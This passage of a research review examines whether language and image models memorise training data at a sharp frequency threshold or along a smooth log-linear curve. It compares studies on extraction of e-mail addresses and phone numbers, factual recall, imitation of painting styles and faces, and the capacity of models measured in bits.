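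One result does point to memorisation at high counts. Nik Khah measured how much the loss of three OLMo-2 models rose when one word of a sentence changed. For the famous lines, the median rise was 0.55 in the 1-billion-parameter model, 0.79 at 7 billion and 0.93 at 13 billion. All three models processed the same lines, so fame alone does not explain why the rise was greater in larger models. In the 13-billion model, however, the rise was already 0.57 for sentences with 100–999 copies, compared with 0.33 for those with 1–9. The uncertainty ranges of those two figures overlap, but the sequence 0.33, 0.57, 0.93 fits a gradual increase at least as well as a threshold at 1,000 copies.

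The flat stretch is also hard to reconcile with Carlini and colleagues, who found that the share of extractable sequences rises steadily between 2 and 900 copies. Context may explain part of the difference. Their extraction test begins with at least 50 tokens of the original passage, whereas a sentence of 10 to 16 words on its own gives a model little context. If so, the score stays flat because the loss on a short sentence is an insensitive measure, and the model may have stored more than that loss can detect.

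### E-mail addresses and telephone numbers

Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026), in *On the Privacy of LLMs*, measured reproduction directly. They used the Enron e-mails, a public collection of about half a million messages from the former US energy company, because The Pile contains a version of it. They collected text generated by seven open models trained on The Pile and checked which e-mail addresses and telephone numbers in it were real ones from the collection. Many were not real. One model produced an average of 1,632 different strings in the form of an e-mail address per run, of which 27 were real. The table shows the share of real addresses and numbers that the models reproduced at least once.

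| Occurrences in The Pile | E-mail addresses | Telephone numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 1.4% |
| 2–3 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 4–5 | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| 6–13 | 0.7% | 3.0% |
| 14–49 (telephone: 14–45) | 2.5% | 6.4% |
| 50 or more (telephone: 46 or more) | 26.9% | 26.3% |

The models reproduced 3 of the 1,806 addresses that occur once and 1,191 of the 4,422 that occur 50 times or more. Makhlouf and colleagues describe the reproduction rate as barely changing up to 13 occurrences and then climbing steeply.

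The rate for addresses starts rising earlier than that, and the rise is fairly regular. Between the 4–5 band and the 6–13 band, the typical count and the rate both roughly double. In the next band, the typical count roughly triples and the rate nearly quadruples. This is close to a power law with an exponent slightly above 1, which has no threshold but can look as if it does. The last band is open-ended and may include addresses that occur thousands of times, so its rate of 26.9% does not show how steeply the curve rises just above 50 occurrences.

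The flat part at the bottom of the curve probably comes from lucky guesses. Many Enron addresses follow the pattern first.last@enron.com, and Makhlouf and colleagues note that a model may produce a real address by following the pattern. Such guesses would give a low rate that hardly depends on frequency. Once reproduction from memory exceeds that rate, the curve seems to turn upwards, even if memorisation had been growing smoothly all along.

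The figures also combine 63 runs with seven models of 70 million to 6 billion parameters, so they do not describe any single model. An address counts as reproduced if any of the models produced it in any run. If each model had a sharp threshold at a different count, the combined figures would change gradually with count.

An address in an e-mail signature recurs in every message and in every reply that quotes it, so many of its copies have the same surrounding text. A model might learn a fact that appears 50 times in 50 different contexts quite differently.

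### Faces and painting styles

One study also reports a threshold for models that generate images from written descriptions. *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?* (Verma, Rassin and colleagues, 2024) defines the "imitation threshold" as the number of training images of a person or an artist's work that a model needs before it can produce a recognisable likeness, and estimates it at 200 to 600 images. The final version of the study, *How Many Images Does It Take?* (Verma, Rassin and colleagues, 2025), gives 200 to 700.

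Verma and colleagues compiled 400 names each of celebrities, politicians, classical artists and modern artists. For every name they estimated the number of matching images in the training data, generated 1,000 images, and scored how closely these resembled the training images. They then ordered the names by frequency and used a change-detection algorithm to find where the average score shifts, taking the first shift as the threshold. For version 1.1 of the open model Stable Diffusion, the threshold was 399 images for celebrities, 284 for politicians, 304 for classical artists and 208 for modern artists. They suggest that politicians need fewer images than celebrities because more photographs of politicians show them alone.

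The algorithm assumes that the sequence consists of stretches with different averages, so it will generally return a dividing point even when the scores rise smoothly. The location of that point also depends on the scoring. In the first version of the study, the threshold for classical artists in the same model was 112 images, little more than a third of the final figure. Before the final version, Verma and colleagues changed the similarity score to compare each generated image with the ten closest training images instead of all of them, and began averaging the threshold over 1,000 random subsets of the names.

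Two checks support the general range. In the first, 15 people rated generated pictures of 40 celebrities, half above the threshold and half below, and their judgements matched the threshold in 82.5% of cases. This is weak support for an exact number, since people can easily tell celebrities with ten images from those with ten thousand. In the second, more informative check, Verma and colleagues trained a model further on concepts it had not seen before, varying the number of images, and found that it needed about 250 to imitate them.

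They also found cases where the count was wrong. The actress Thandiwe Newton had a high imitation score but a count of only 172 images. Captions also call her Thandie Newton, and that name adds another 12,177 images.

Verma and colleagues distinguish imitation from replication, in which a model reproduces a particular training image. A new image in the style of Van Gogh need not copy any of his paintings, so their threshold, like that of Merullo and colleagues, has less to do with memorisation than with what a model can do with patterns shared by many examples.

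### The reported thresholds compared

Three of the five studies in the table below report a change near 1,000, but one counts citations, another counts co-occurrences of two names, and the third counts copies of a sentence. These units have no fixed conversion between them, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

| Study | Model | Unit counted | Reported threshold | Behaviour measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
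| Niimi | GPT-4.1 | Citations of a paper | About 90 (inflection point) and 1,248 (saturation point) | Similarity of a generated reference to the real one |
| Merullo and colleagues | OLMo-7B, GPT-J, OLMo-1B | Co-occurrences of subject and object, averaged over a relation | About 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 | Whether one matrix fits the whole relation |
| Nik Khah | OLMo-2 1B | Exact copies of a sentence | Around 1,000 | Whether the loss separates the sentence from controls |
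| Makhlouf and colleagues | Seven open models, combined | Occurrences of an address or number | Above 13 | Share of addresses and numbers reproduced |
| Verma and colleagues | Four image generators | Images of a person or an artist's work | 200–700 | Recognisable likeness in new images |

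## The view that recall rises smoothly with the logarithm of frequency

The previous studies each looked for and found a frequency at which a model's behaviour changes. Researchers who plot recall over a wide range of frequencies have mostly found a smooth rise with no such threshold. In their view, recall rises linearly with the logarithm of frequency until it nears its maximum.

### The studies of 2022

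Carlini and colleagues grouped their sequences finely enough to reveal a threshold if there had been one. One group held sequences with 6 to 8 copies, and another held those with 724 to 861, where the highest count was only about 19% above the lowest. If the models had begun to reproduce passages at, say, 200 copies, the extractable share would have jumped between two neighbouring groups. Instead it rose linearly with the logarithm of the count. The models also reproduced a few passages that had only a handful of copies, so a low count did not rule out memorisation.

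The line is an average, though, over sequences of 50 to 500 tokens, and longer prompts bring out more memorised text. If recall jumped at 20 copies for long prompts and at 300 for short ones, the average would climb in several small steps that look like a slope. Shilov and colleagues also argue in *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) that near-copies confound any study that relies on the duplicates already in The Pile, because two passages with ten exact copies each may differ greatly in their number of near-copies. Both effects would smooth out a step, so the straight line is weaker evidence against a threshold than it first appears.

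*Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel, 2022) measured how often models of 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters produce a training sequence when they generate text without a prompt from the corpus. The models generated a sequence with 10 copies about 1,000 times as often as a sequence with one. This fits a power law with an exponent of about 3, and the data showed no jump. The curve would still look like a jump on linear axes, because an exponent of 3 gives relative rates of 1, 8, 125 and 1,000 at 1, 2, 5 and 10 copies.

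Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, studied the recall of facts rather than passages. They used software that recognises names to count the training documents relevant to each question. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", these were the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The accuracy of BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters, rose from 25% for questions with about 10 relevant documents to above 55% for those with 10,000, or about ten percentage points for each tenfold increase. They found similar trends in a second family of open models, GPT-Neo, and on a second set of questions.

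People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, which suggests that questions about rare facts are not simply harder. Kandpal and colleagues also tested causation. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters, then trained another after deleting every relevant document for a sample of questions, which removed about 30% of the corpus. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents and hardly changed on those that had few. This shows that the documents matter, but it doesn't show the shape of the curve, because the researchers deleted all the documents for a question rather than some of them.

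The document counts were rough. Of 300 documents checked by hand, 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant. If the counts were consistently three times too high, the curve would shift sideways but keep its shape, because log(*n*/3) = log *n* − log 3. Any reported threshold, however, would also be three times too high.

### What later work has confirmed

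The link between repetition and extraction is well supported. *FictionalQA* (2025), a study of memorisation that uses invented facts, calls it the most widely corroborated result in the field. Most of the evidence confirms that extraction rises with repetition, but much less of it addresses the shape of that rise.

Text that is repeated often in a natural corpus may also be simple, and so easy for a model to complete without memorising it. Wei and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning texts at random to six levels of repetition, and memorisation still rose with the number of copies. Because most of their levels are four times apart, the experiment can't show how sharply memorisation changes within a fourfold range. The number of copies at which the rise seems to begin also depends on the measure. For one set of passages, memorisation was detectable from the loss at 4 copies but from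 an exact-match test only at 16.

Nishida and colleagues repeated Kandpal and colleagues' analysis of factual recall, using ten models with public training data and from 400 million to 32 billion parameters. In every model, accuracy had a positive and statistically significant correlation with the logarithm of the number of times the corpus mentions the person or thing in the question.

*Apertus* (2025) describes one clear exception, two open models with 8 and 70 billion parameters trained with a "goldfish loss". This method leaves some tokens of each passage out of the loss, so the model never learns to predict a passage as an unbroken sequence. The developers inserted passages from old books into the training data at different frequencies and compared the models' continuations with the originals. The overlap stayed at about 0.18, the level for unrelated books, however often a passage had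 appeared. Some of the low scores came from output that repeated itself, so the result overstates how well the method prevented recall. Still, it suggests that the rise with frequency depends on how language models are usually trained.

The survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) lists as open questions whether the effect of duplication differs between kinds of text, such as code and prose, and how it develops during training.

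### Recall as a function of encounters

In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tracked how factual recall develops during training. They tested snapshots of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on 1,197 facts in each of twelve languages, and counted the training documents that contain both the subject and the object of each fact. After 5,000 and 10,000 training steps, the logarithm of this count correlated only weakly with the chance of a correct answer. The correlation was 0.95 by 30,000 steps and 0.93 at the end of training, after 400,000 steps.

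These correlations are less decisive than they look. Suppose that recall were a perfect step, with no facts known in the lower half of the logarithmic scale and all of them known in the upper half. The correlation across evenly spaced frequencies would still be about 0.87. Stronger support comes from the plots for individual languages, where recall also rises with frequency. (The thresholds that Merullo and colleagues report for linear representations concern how a model stores a whole relation, so they don't conflict with a smooth rise in recall.)

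Liu and colleagues also looked for the count that best separates recalled facts from the rest in each language. The table below shows some of their results.

| Language | Best cut-off (documents) | Facts classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 12 | 60% |
| English | 108 | 82% |
| Russian | 370 | 72% |
| Chinese | 502 | 75% |
| Catalan | 2,506 | 63% |
| Arabic | 3,485 | 83% |

The cut-offs differ by a factor of almost 300 within a single model. A best cut-off exists even if recall rises smoothly, because it falls wherever the chance of recall passes one half. A sharp threshold would classify nearly every fact correctly, and none of these cut-offs comes close to that. In English, the model answered about 80% of the questions correctly after 50,000 steps and improved little afterwards. Predicting success every time, regardless of frequency, would therefore do almost as well as the cut-off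 at 108. Part of the error in Spanish and Catalan probably comes from facts that the model learned in English. Liu and colleagues found that this transfer helps mainly with names of people and places.

*From Data to Knowledge* rejects the search for such a point. A model may answer correctly at one stage of training and wrongly later, and it may guess a fact from related ones, so there may be no single moment at which it learns the fact. The study instead treats the chance of a correct answer as a continuous function of the number of encounters *x*:

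*F*(*x*) = 1 − (*L*₀ + *x*₀/(1 + *x*)^α)

Here *L*₀ is the error rate that remains however often the fact appears, *x*₀ sets the starting point, and α measures how quickly a model learns. Christoph, Ploner and colleagues trained eight models of four designs, with 172 to 432 million parameters, on English Wikipedia and tested them on multiple-choice questions. The fit gave *L*₀ = 0 and *x*₀ = 0.88, with α between 0.084 and 0.120. For the best model, the formula gives an accuracy of 12% with no encounters, 34% with 10, 49% with 100, 62% with 1,000 and 71% with 10,000, and has no sudden change.

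However, the formula underestimates accuracy on common facts. The same model correctly answered 85.4% of the questions about facts with at least 1,024 occurrences, well above what the formula gives at 1,000 or even 10,000. This is probably because the overall accuracies imply that these facts make up only about 3% of the questions, so the rare facts largely determine the fit. The real curve may be steeper at the upper end. But the difference between 32.7% accuracy below 1,024 occurrences and 85.4% above it is not evidence of a threshold at that count, since any smooth rise gives a large difference when split into two groups.

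### Ceilings and axes

The clearest data on the upper end of the curve come from invented facts, because researchers can control how often a model sees them. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) made up 2,048 facts, such as "Arqous is a spice extracted from celery stalks". They wrote a few hundred short texts about each fact, such as advertisements and forum replies, and mixed these into the training data of models with 360 million parameters. They tested each fact with five multiple-choice questions, each with four options. Accuracy started at 34%, rose steeply up to about 300 exposures, and levelled off at about 96% near 1,000.

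The steep start and the plateau both fit a single logarithmic process that reaches a ceiling. If accuracy rose exactly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of exposures (plus one), from 34% at zero to 96% at 1,000, it would already be 85% after 300, and another tenfold increase at the same rate would take it to 117%. A defender of the threshold view could argue that the plateau marks a change from learning the fact to having it, but accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so it has to level off whatever happens inside the model.

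Gaber and colleagues describe the curve as "log-like". In one of their bilingual models, a logarithmic curve accounted for 88% of the variation in accuracy, against 77% for a straight line in the raw number of exposures. In a model with 7 billion parameters, the figures were 92% and 58%. They fitted these curves to only four levels of exposure in each language (0, 20, 100 and 1,000) and did not compare the logarithmic curve with an S-shaped one. The results are therefore stronger evidence against a constant gain per exposure than against a threshold.

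The ceiling also depends on the test. When Gaber and colleagues used people with common names instead of invented things, accuracy began at 60% and levelled off at about 87%, which they attribute to confusion with real people or to poorly generated questions. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller corpus supplied missing personal details almost perfectly after 16 copies when the prompt contained the rest of the biography, but did much worse when the prompt gave only the person's name. Because the saturation point changes with the prompt, it can't mark a fixed change in how the model stores the fact.

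The ceiling also explains a pattern that Niimi treats as a sign of verbatim recall. Among the references from GPT-4.1, the scatter around the fitted line narrows as citations increase. Scores near a ceiling have little room to vary. A yes-or-no outcome with probability *p* has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when *p* is 0.5 and less than 0.05 when *p* is 0.95. A smooth rise in recall would also produce scores bunched near the top.

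The same data can look abrupt or gradual depending on the choice of axis. If accuracy rises by ten points for each tenfold increase in relevant documents, which is close to the result for BLOOM-176B, the plot is a straight line on a logarithmic axis, but on a linear axis it rises steeply and then flattens.

| Relevant documents | Accuracy | Position on a logarithmic axis (1 to 10,000) | Position on a linear axis (0 to 10,000) |
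|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25% | 25 mm | 0.1 mm |
| 100 | 35% | 50 mm | 1 mm |
| 1,000 | 45% | 75 mm | 10 mm |
| 10,000 | 55% | 100 mm | 100 mm |

On the logarithmic axis the points form a straight line. On the linear axis, accuracy rises from 25% to 45% within the first 10 mm and by only ten more points over the remaining 90 mm. Most people would see a corner near 1,000 documents and might call it a threshold. If the chart stopped at 1,000 documents, the corner would appear near 100 instead, because that count would lie 10 mm from the left edge. A real step would stay at the same count on either axis, whatever range the chart covered.

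A plateau is therefore not evidence that the mechanism has changed, nor is it evidence against a change, since further changes inside the model don't show up in a score that has reached its ceiling. Smith and colleagues allow for the flattening by modelling the score as an S-shaped function of a combination of the logarithms of model size and topic frequency. The underlying quantity keeps rising steadily while the score levels off.

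### Steep curves in fine-tuned models

The ceiling explains why curves flatten at the top, but not why some rise steeply in the middle. The steepest rises come from fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) fine-tuned four small open models on data containing 800 e-mail addresses and telephone numbers, each inserted 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 times. Training passed over the data three times, so 50 copies meant 150 exposures. The researchers then gave each model the text that had preceded an address or number and checked whether the output contained it. The table shows the share that each model reproduced, averaged over three training runs.

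| Copies | LLaMA-3.2-1B | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-3-1B | VaultGemma-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.8% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 9.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 16.4% | 46.9% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 64.4% | 88.1% | 1.1% | 0% |
| 20 | 94.7% | 94.0% | 7.7% | 6.3% |
| 50 | 100% | 100% | 61.7% | 45.8% |

A log-linear rule fits these figures badly. Gemma-3 gains nothing between 1 and 5 copies but 54 points between 20 and 50. The logistic curve fits much better, with a steepness *k* of roughly 3 around the midpoint in all four models. This gives a transition width of about 4, compared with about 4,500 for Niimi's curve. LLaMA's rate rises from 10% to 90% between about 4 and 16 copies, which is close to a threshold in practice.

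Repetition itself increases recall. Noor and colleagues also inserted the same 50 items into Gemma-2 at different frequencies, which ruled out differences between items as the explanation. The share reproduced rose from 0% at one copy to 36% at 5, 90% at 10 and 98% at 50. Under greedy decoding a model either reproduces an item or does not, and 49 of the 50 items switched from not reproduced to reproduced. The smooth rise is in the share of items that have switched.

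Part of the difference from the pretraining studies probably comes from the material. Noor and colleagues tested short strings of two kinds in a single format, which may all need a similar number of copies. They also counted a string as recalled only if it was complete, which itself steepens a curve. Carlini and colleagues mixed passages from a whole corpus. If each passage has its own steep curve and the midpoints fall at widely different frequencies, the average rises slowly. A log-linear average can therefore hide sharp changes in single passages, which is the main weakness of the smooth view as an account of any one passage.

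These steep curves do not show that one frequency is special, because their position varies so much. The midpoint lies at about 5 copies for Gemma-2 and 8 for LLaMA, but at about 43 for Gemma-3 and a little over 50 for VaultGemma. The midpoint also changes with the training method. When Noor and colleagues limited how much any single example could change the weights, LLaMA reproduced 2.2% of the items at 10 copies instead of 64.4%, though it still reached 100% at 50. When they also added random noise to the weight updates, known as differentially private training, none of the four models reproduced a single item even at 50 copies, though their performance on other tasks fell.

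Noor and colleagues treat the count at which extraction first occurs as only a descriptive summary, because one vulnerable item can determine it and it varies between training runs. For LLaMA, it was 2 copies in some runs and 5 in others. Their main result is the whole curve.

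## The view that the threshold depends on the size of the model

Noor and colleagues fine-tuned four models on the same data and found midpoints ranging from about 5 copies to just over 50. One explanation for such differences is capacity. A model's fixed number of weights limits how much it can store, so common items may fill the space and leave none for rare ones. A larger model would have room for rarer items and therefore a lower threshold. The largest model in that experiment did have the lowest midpoint, but the midpoints of the other three, all with about 1 billion parameters, varied sixfold, so size can't be the whole explanation.

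A made-up example shows how a limited capacity could produce a threshold. Suppose the item of rank *r* in a corpus appears 1,000,000/*r* times, so the most common item appears 1,000,000 times and the next 500,000 times. (Word frequencies in natural text roughly follow this pattern, known as Zipf's law.) Suppose also that a model has room for 1,000 items and holds the most common ones. The least common item it holds appears 1,000 times, so its threshold is 1,000. A model with room for 10,000 items would have a threshold of 100.

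The threshold also depends on the corpus. If the corpus doubles and keeps the same mix, every item appears twice as often, but the smaller model still holds only 1,000 items, so its threshold rises to 2,000. In this example, whether the model holds an item depends on the item's share of the corpus, not its raw count. This agrees with Wei and colleagues' finding that the same number of copies led to less memorisation in a larger corpus.

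The threshold is sharp because of the assumptions that every item takes up the same space, that the model stores an item completely or not at all, and that the most common items get the space. The first two are too simple, since texts and facts differ in how many repetitions they need. The third has some theoretical support.

### How common items crowd out rare ones

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, studied a small mathematical model that learns several tasks at once and has room for only *N* features. Each task needs many features, some more useful than others. The model does best overall if it ranks every feature by its utility,

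utility = frequency of the task × usefulness of the feature within the task,

and keeps the top *N*.

Suppose two tasks each have features with usefulness 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, and the rarer task makes up a share π of the training data. If the common task filled all the places in a model with room for three features, its weakest feature would have a utility of (1 − π)/9. The rare task's best feature has a utility of π, so the model learns it only if π is greater than (1 − π)/9, which means above 10% of the data. With room for ten features, the threshold is about 1%. The threshold for learning the rare task's first feature is sharp and falls as the model grows, but the model's score on that task still improves in small steps, one feature at a time.

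Huang and colleagues trained their small model for 100,000 steps and saw no further improvement when they trained it up to ten times longer. They attributed this to forgetting. When they withheld a rare task for 1,280 steps at a time, small models learned some of it at each appearance and lost it again while training on the common tasks. Larger models had already learned the common tasks well enough that further training on them barely changed the weights, so they retained what they had learned of the rare task until it next appeared. Chang and colleagues described the same gains and losses for single facts, but did not link them to model size.

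Huang and colleagues trained OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with new tasks at controlled frequencies. Only the larger models learned the tasks that were both rare and complex. This is good evidence that larger models can learn things that occur less often, because the researchers set both size and frequency. But a task is a skill with many examples, so the result may not carry over to a single passage or fact.

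### Signal and interference

Smith and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for facts, but they assume that facts interfere with one another more as space in the model gets tighter, and that the model never completely runs out of space to store them.

A model represents each fact as a vector in a space of *N* dimensions. It holds far more facts than it has dimensions, so the vectors cannot all be at right angles, and each overlaps slightly with the others. Researchers call this superposition. Two random vectors of length 1 typically overlap by about 1/√*N*, which is 0.1 in 100 dimensions and 0.01 in 10,000. When the model retrieves one fact, it also picks up noise from these overlaps.

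The signal for a fact grows with its frequency *f*. Smith and colleagues write the signal as *f*^*b*, so the model recalls the fact only if

*f*^*b* > 1/√*N*.

The number of dimensions grows with the number of parameters *P*, and they assume that *N* is proportional to *P*^*g*, with *g* no greater than 1. Solving for *f* gives the lowest frequency at which the model recalls a fact:

*f*\* ∝ *P*^(−*g*/2*b*).

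If *b* and *g* are both 1, a model ten times larger has a threshold about 3.2 times lower. If *g* is 0.4, which Smith and colleagues infer from the widths of existing models, the threshold is only 1.6 times lower.

They then go from single facts to whole topics. Within a topic, they assume, a few facts are common and most are rare, so the fact of rank *k* has the frequency

*f*ₖ = *c S*^δ *k*^(−*z*),

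where *S* is the number of scholarly works on the topic and *z* measures how quickly frequency falls with rank. The exponent δ is below 1 because a new paper usually adds new facts as well as repeating old ones. The model recalls every fact with a frequency above *f*\*, and the number of such facts is

*k*\* = (*c S*^δ / *f*\*)^(1/*z*) ∝ *S*^(δ/*z*) · *P*^(*g*/2*bz*).

The logarithm of *k*\* is therefore a constant plus a multiple of log *S* plus a multiple of log *P*. Dividing *k*\* by the number of facts in the topic gives the share recalled. The formula can give a share above 1, which is impossible, so Smith and colleagues pass its logarithm through a logistic function, σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), which keeps the result between 0 and 1:

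score = σ(α log₁₀ *P* + β log₁₀ *S* + γ).

In this theory, each fact has a sharp threshold, but the score for a topic rises smoothly because its facts occur at many frequencies. Averaging over passages can similarly hide sharp changes in individual passages.

Smith and colleagues list their assumptions. They cannot check any of the three power laws (for the signal, the dimensions, and the frequency of facts in a topic) individually, because the data determine only combinations of the exponents. They chose the logistic function for convenience, and the theory does not imply it. The value 1/√*N* describes a typical overlap between two facts, but the total noise also depends on how many other facts compete and how strong they are. They have some independent support for the Zipf pattern, having measured *z* at 1.23 across 65,026 subjects in OpenAlex, a public index of scholarly works.

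### The test on 38 models

To test the formula, Smith and colleagues asked 38 models for ten academic references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from energy, on which OpenAlex lists 8.6 million works, to the prevention of school dropout in rural areas, on which it lists 32. The models produced 8,913 references. An automated service, SourceVerify, compared each one with scholarly databases and scored its title, authors, year, venue and identifier, subtracting points for details that contradicted the record. Another language model judged whether the reference was relevant. The two scores were multiplied to give a quality score from 0 to 1.

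Smith co-founded SourceVerify and so has a financial interest in it. The other researchers checked it against human ratings and found that it agreed with 94.4% of them. In every disagreement, the service had failed to confirm a real paper, so the scores are, if anything, slightly too low.

Smith and colleagues fitted the formula to 16 dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. It explained 60% of the variance across 384 combinations of model and topic, with model size alone accounting for 42 percentage points and topic frequency adding 18. Within a single family of models, size and topic together explained 74–94%.

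Much of the formula's error comes from differences between models of the same size. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.61 and Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.45, while Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.32 and Qwen3 8B scored 0.05. Larger and newer models may also have better training data, which may explain some of the apparent effect of size. Smith and colleagues say that only controlled training experiments could separate the effects of size and data.

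### How far the midpoint moves

The fitted values are α = 1.48, β = 0.46 and γ = −5.19, with *P* in billions of parameters. The score is one half where the expression inside σ is zero, so the midpoint in topic size is

log₁₀ *S*₀ = (5.19 − 1.48 log₁₀ *P*) / 0.46.

Making the model ten times larger adds 1 to log₁₀ *P* and lowers log₁₀ *S*₀ by 1.48/0.46, or 3.2. The midpoint therefore falls by a factor of about 1,650.

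| Parameters | Works on a topic at which the score is 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 10 billion | 116 million |
| 100 billion | 70,000 |
| 1 trillion | 43 |

The first row is an extrapolation, because no topic in the study has more than 8.6 million works. The factor of 1,650 is also imprecise. The standard errors that Smith and colleagues report for α and β are consistent with factors from about 700 to 3,600, and when they scored only whether the title was right, the fitted values implied a factor of 10,000.

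The curve is so flat that a modest rise in the score moves its midpoint a long way. For a model with 100 billion parameters, the formula gives a score of 0.18 on the smallest topic and 0.72 on the largest, which has 270,000 times as many works. Raising the score from 0.1 to 0.9 would take a topic more than a billion times as large. The formula therefore supports the claim that larger models need less repetition, but it does not describe a threshold at a particular topic size.

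The number of works on a topic, like the number of citations, is only a proxy for frequency. If the frequency of a fact grows as the square root of the topic's size (δ = 0.5), the factor of 1,650 falls to about 40.

### Citation counts of the recalled papers

Smith and colleagues checked this more directly using citation counts. If a model recalls a paper only when the paper is common enough, larger models should recall less-cited papers. They compared the median citation count of the papers that each model referenced correctly, across the ten dense models with at least 50 matched references. The median was 2,419 citations for Llama 3.1 8B, 806 for the 405-billion version, and 589 for a further-trained variant of the larger model. Across the ten models, the median was proportional to *P*^(−0.35), where *P* is the number of parameters, so a tenfold increase in size cut it by a factor of about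 2.2.

If citations are proportional to frequency, that exponent lies between the −0.2 and −0.5 that the theory gives for the two values of *g* above. This supports the theory only roughly, because the median citation count of the correct references is not a threshold. The prompt asked for ten relevant references, and a model that could recall obscure papers might still list famous ones, so the median would understate how far the threshold had fallen.

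If this trend holds for other models, Niimi's figures of about 90 and 1,248 citations would apply only to GPT-4.1, and larger or smaller models would have different ones.

### Capacity measured in bits

Both accounts depend on the model's capacity, but neither measures it. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated that capacity directly, in bits.

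Their method rests on the link between prediction and compression. A model that gives a passage *x* the probability *p*(*x*) can encode it in −log₂ *p*(*x*) bits, so a better prediction means a shorter code. A model can predict some text without having seen it, such as the answer to "What is 2¹⁰⁰?", so Morris and colleagues compare the trained model with a reference model that stands for general knowledge of the language. The "unintended memorisation" of *x* is the number of bits that the trained model saves beyond the reference:

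log₂ [max(*p*_trained(*x*), *p*_ref(*x*)) / *p*_ref(*x*)].

If the reference model needs 200 bits to encode a passage and the trained model needs 120, the trained model has memorised 80 bits of it. This measure is close to memorisation in the broad sense, and it gives an amount, whereas an extraction test gives only a yes or no.

To find the maximum, they trained small models on random sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048. The sequences have no patterns to learn, so a model can do well only by memorising them, and each contains 64 × 11 = 704 bits. The total number of memorised bits rose with the size of the dataset and then levelled off, at a maximum proportional to the number of parameters, about 3.6 bits each. For a model with 6.9 million parameters, the maximum was about 25 million bits, enough for about 36,000 sequences. Storing each parameter with 32 bits of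 precision instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so the models did not use most of the extra precision for memorisation.

These models had at most 20 million parameters. Morris and colleagues point out that their figure is a lower bound, because training may not make the best possible use of the weights. Allen-Zhu and Li had earlier estimated about 2 bits per parameter.

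The proportional growth is somewhat at odds with Smith and colleagues' theory. With *b* and *g* set to 1 and *z* to 1.23, their formula implies that a tenfold larger model recalls about 2.6 times as many facts, whereas Morris and colleagues' measurements imply that it stores ten times as much information. Other values of *b* would remove the conflict, but nobody has measured *b*.

### The transition from memorising to generalising

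Morris and colleagues then replaced the random sequences with deduplicated 64-token passages of web text. A model trained on a small set memorised nearly all of it and, given the first 32 tokens of any training passage, could reproduce the rest. As the set grew, unintended memorisation rose until the data exceeded the model's capacity, and then fell. The turning point came at around 100,000 passages, depending on the size of the model, and predictions on unseen text began to improve at the same point. With enough data, the models completed training passages no more often than unseen ones, so the remaining successes came from general knowledge of English. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model that can no longer store every passage separately has to save space by using what the passages have in common.

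The 2025 version calls this change "grokking", a term for generalisation that appears suddenly and late in training. The conference version, *How much can language models memorize?*, drops the term and describes only a fall in unintended memorisation as models begin to generalise. It received an honourable mention at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. In *Announcing the ICML 2026 Awards* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026), the organisers praise how it separates the two kinds of memorisation and call the figure of 3.6 bits a "bold claim".

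The transition depends on the size of the model. Morris and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts, from capacity per training passage, how well a test based on the loss can tell training passages from unseen ones, where a score of 0.5 means guessing. They then used the formula to choose dataset sizes for two larger models.

| Bits of capacity per passage | Predicted score | Model with 124 million parameters | Model with 1.56 billion parameters |
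|---|---|---|---|
| 297 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 73 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| 33 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.55 |

The larger model has 12.6 times as many parameters and was trained on 12.6 times as many passages in each row. The two models' scores are close, so the ratio of data to capacity is what matters. The formula is least accurate in the middle, where the curve is steepest.

### Distinct items and repeated items

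Niimi reports a change from generalising to memorising as frequency rises. Morris and colleagues seem to have found the reverse, but they varied a different quantity. They increased the number of distinct passages, each occurring once, whereas studies of repetition increase the count of a single item and leave the rest of the corpus much as it was.

Suppose that storing one passage in full takes up as much space in a model as learning one general pattern. Storing the passage saves 200 bits each time it appears in the data, while the pattern saves one bit on every passage. If the data consist of 100 passages that each appear once, the pattern saves only 100 bits, so storing a passage saves more. With a million such passages, the pattern saves a million bits, so training favours the pattern. But if one of those passages appears 5,000 times, storing it also saves a million bits, and the model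 may gain as much from memorising that passage as from learning the pattern, even though the model generalises on the rest.

A frequency threshold can therefore arise only once the data exceed the model's capacity and it can no longer memorise every item. Below that point, the model can memorise even items that occur once. A larger model reaches this point at a larger dataset size and needs fewer copies to memorise a single item.

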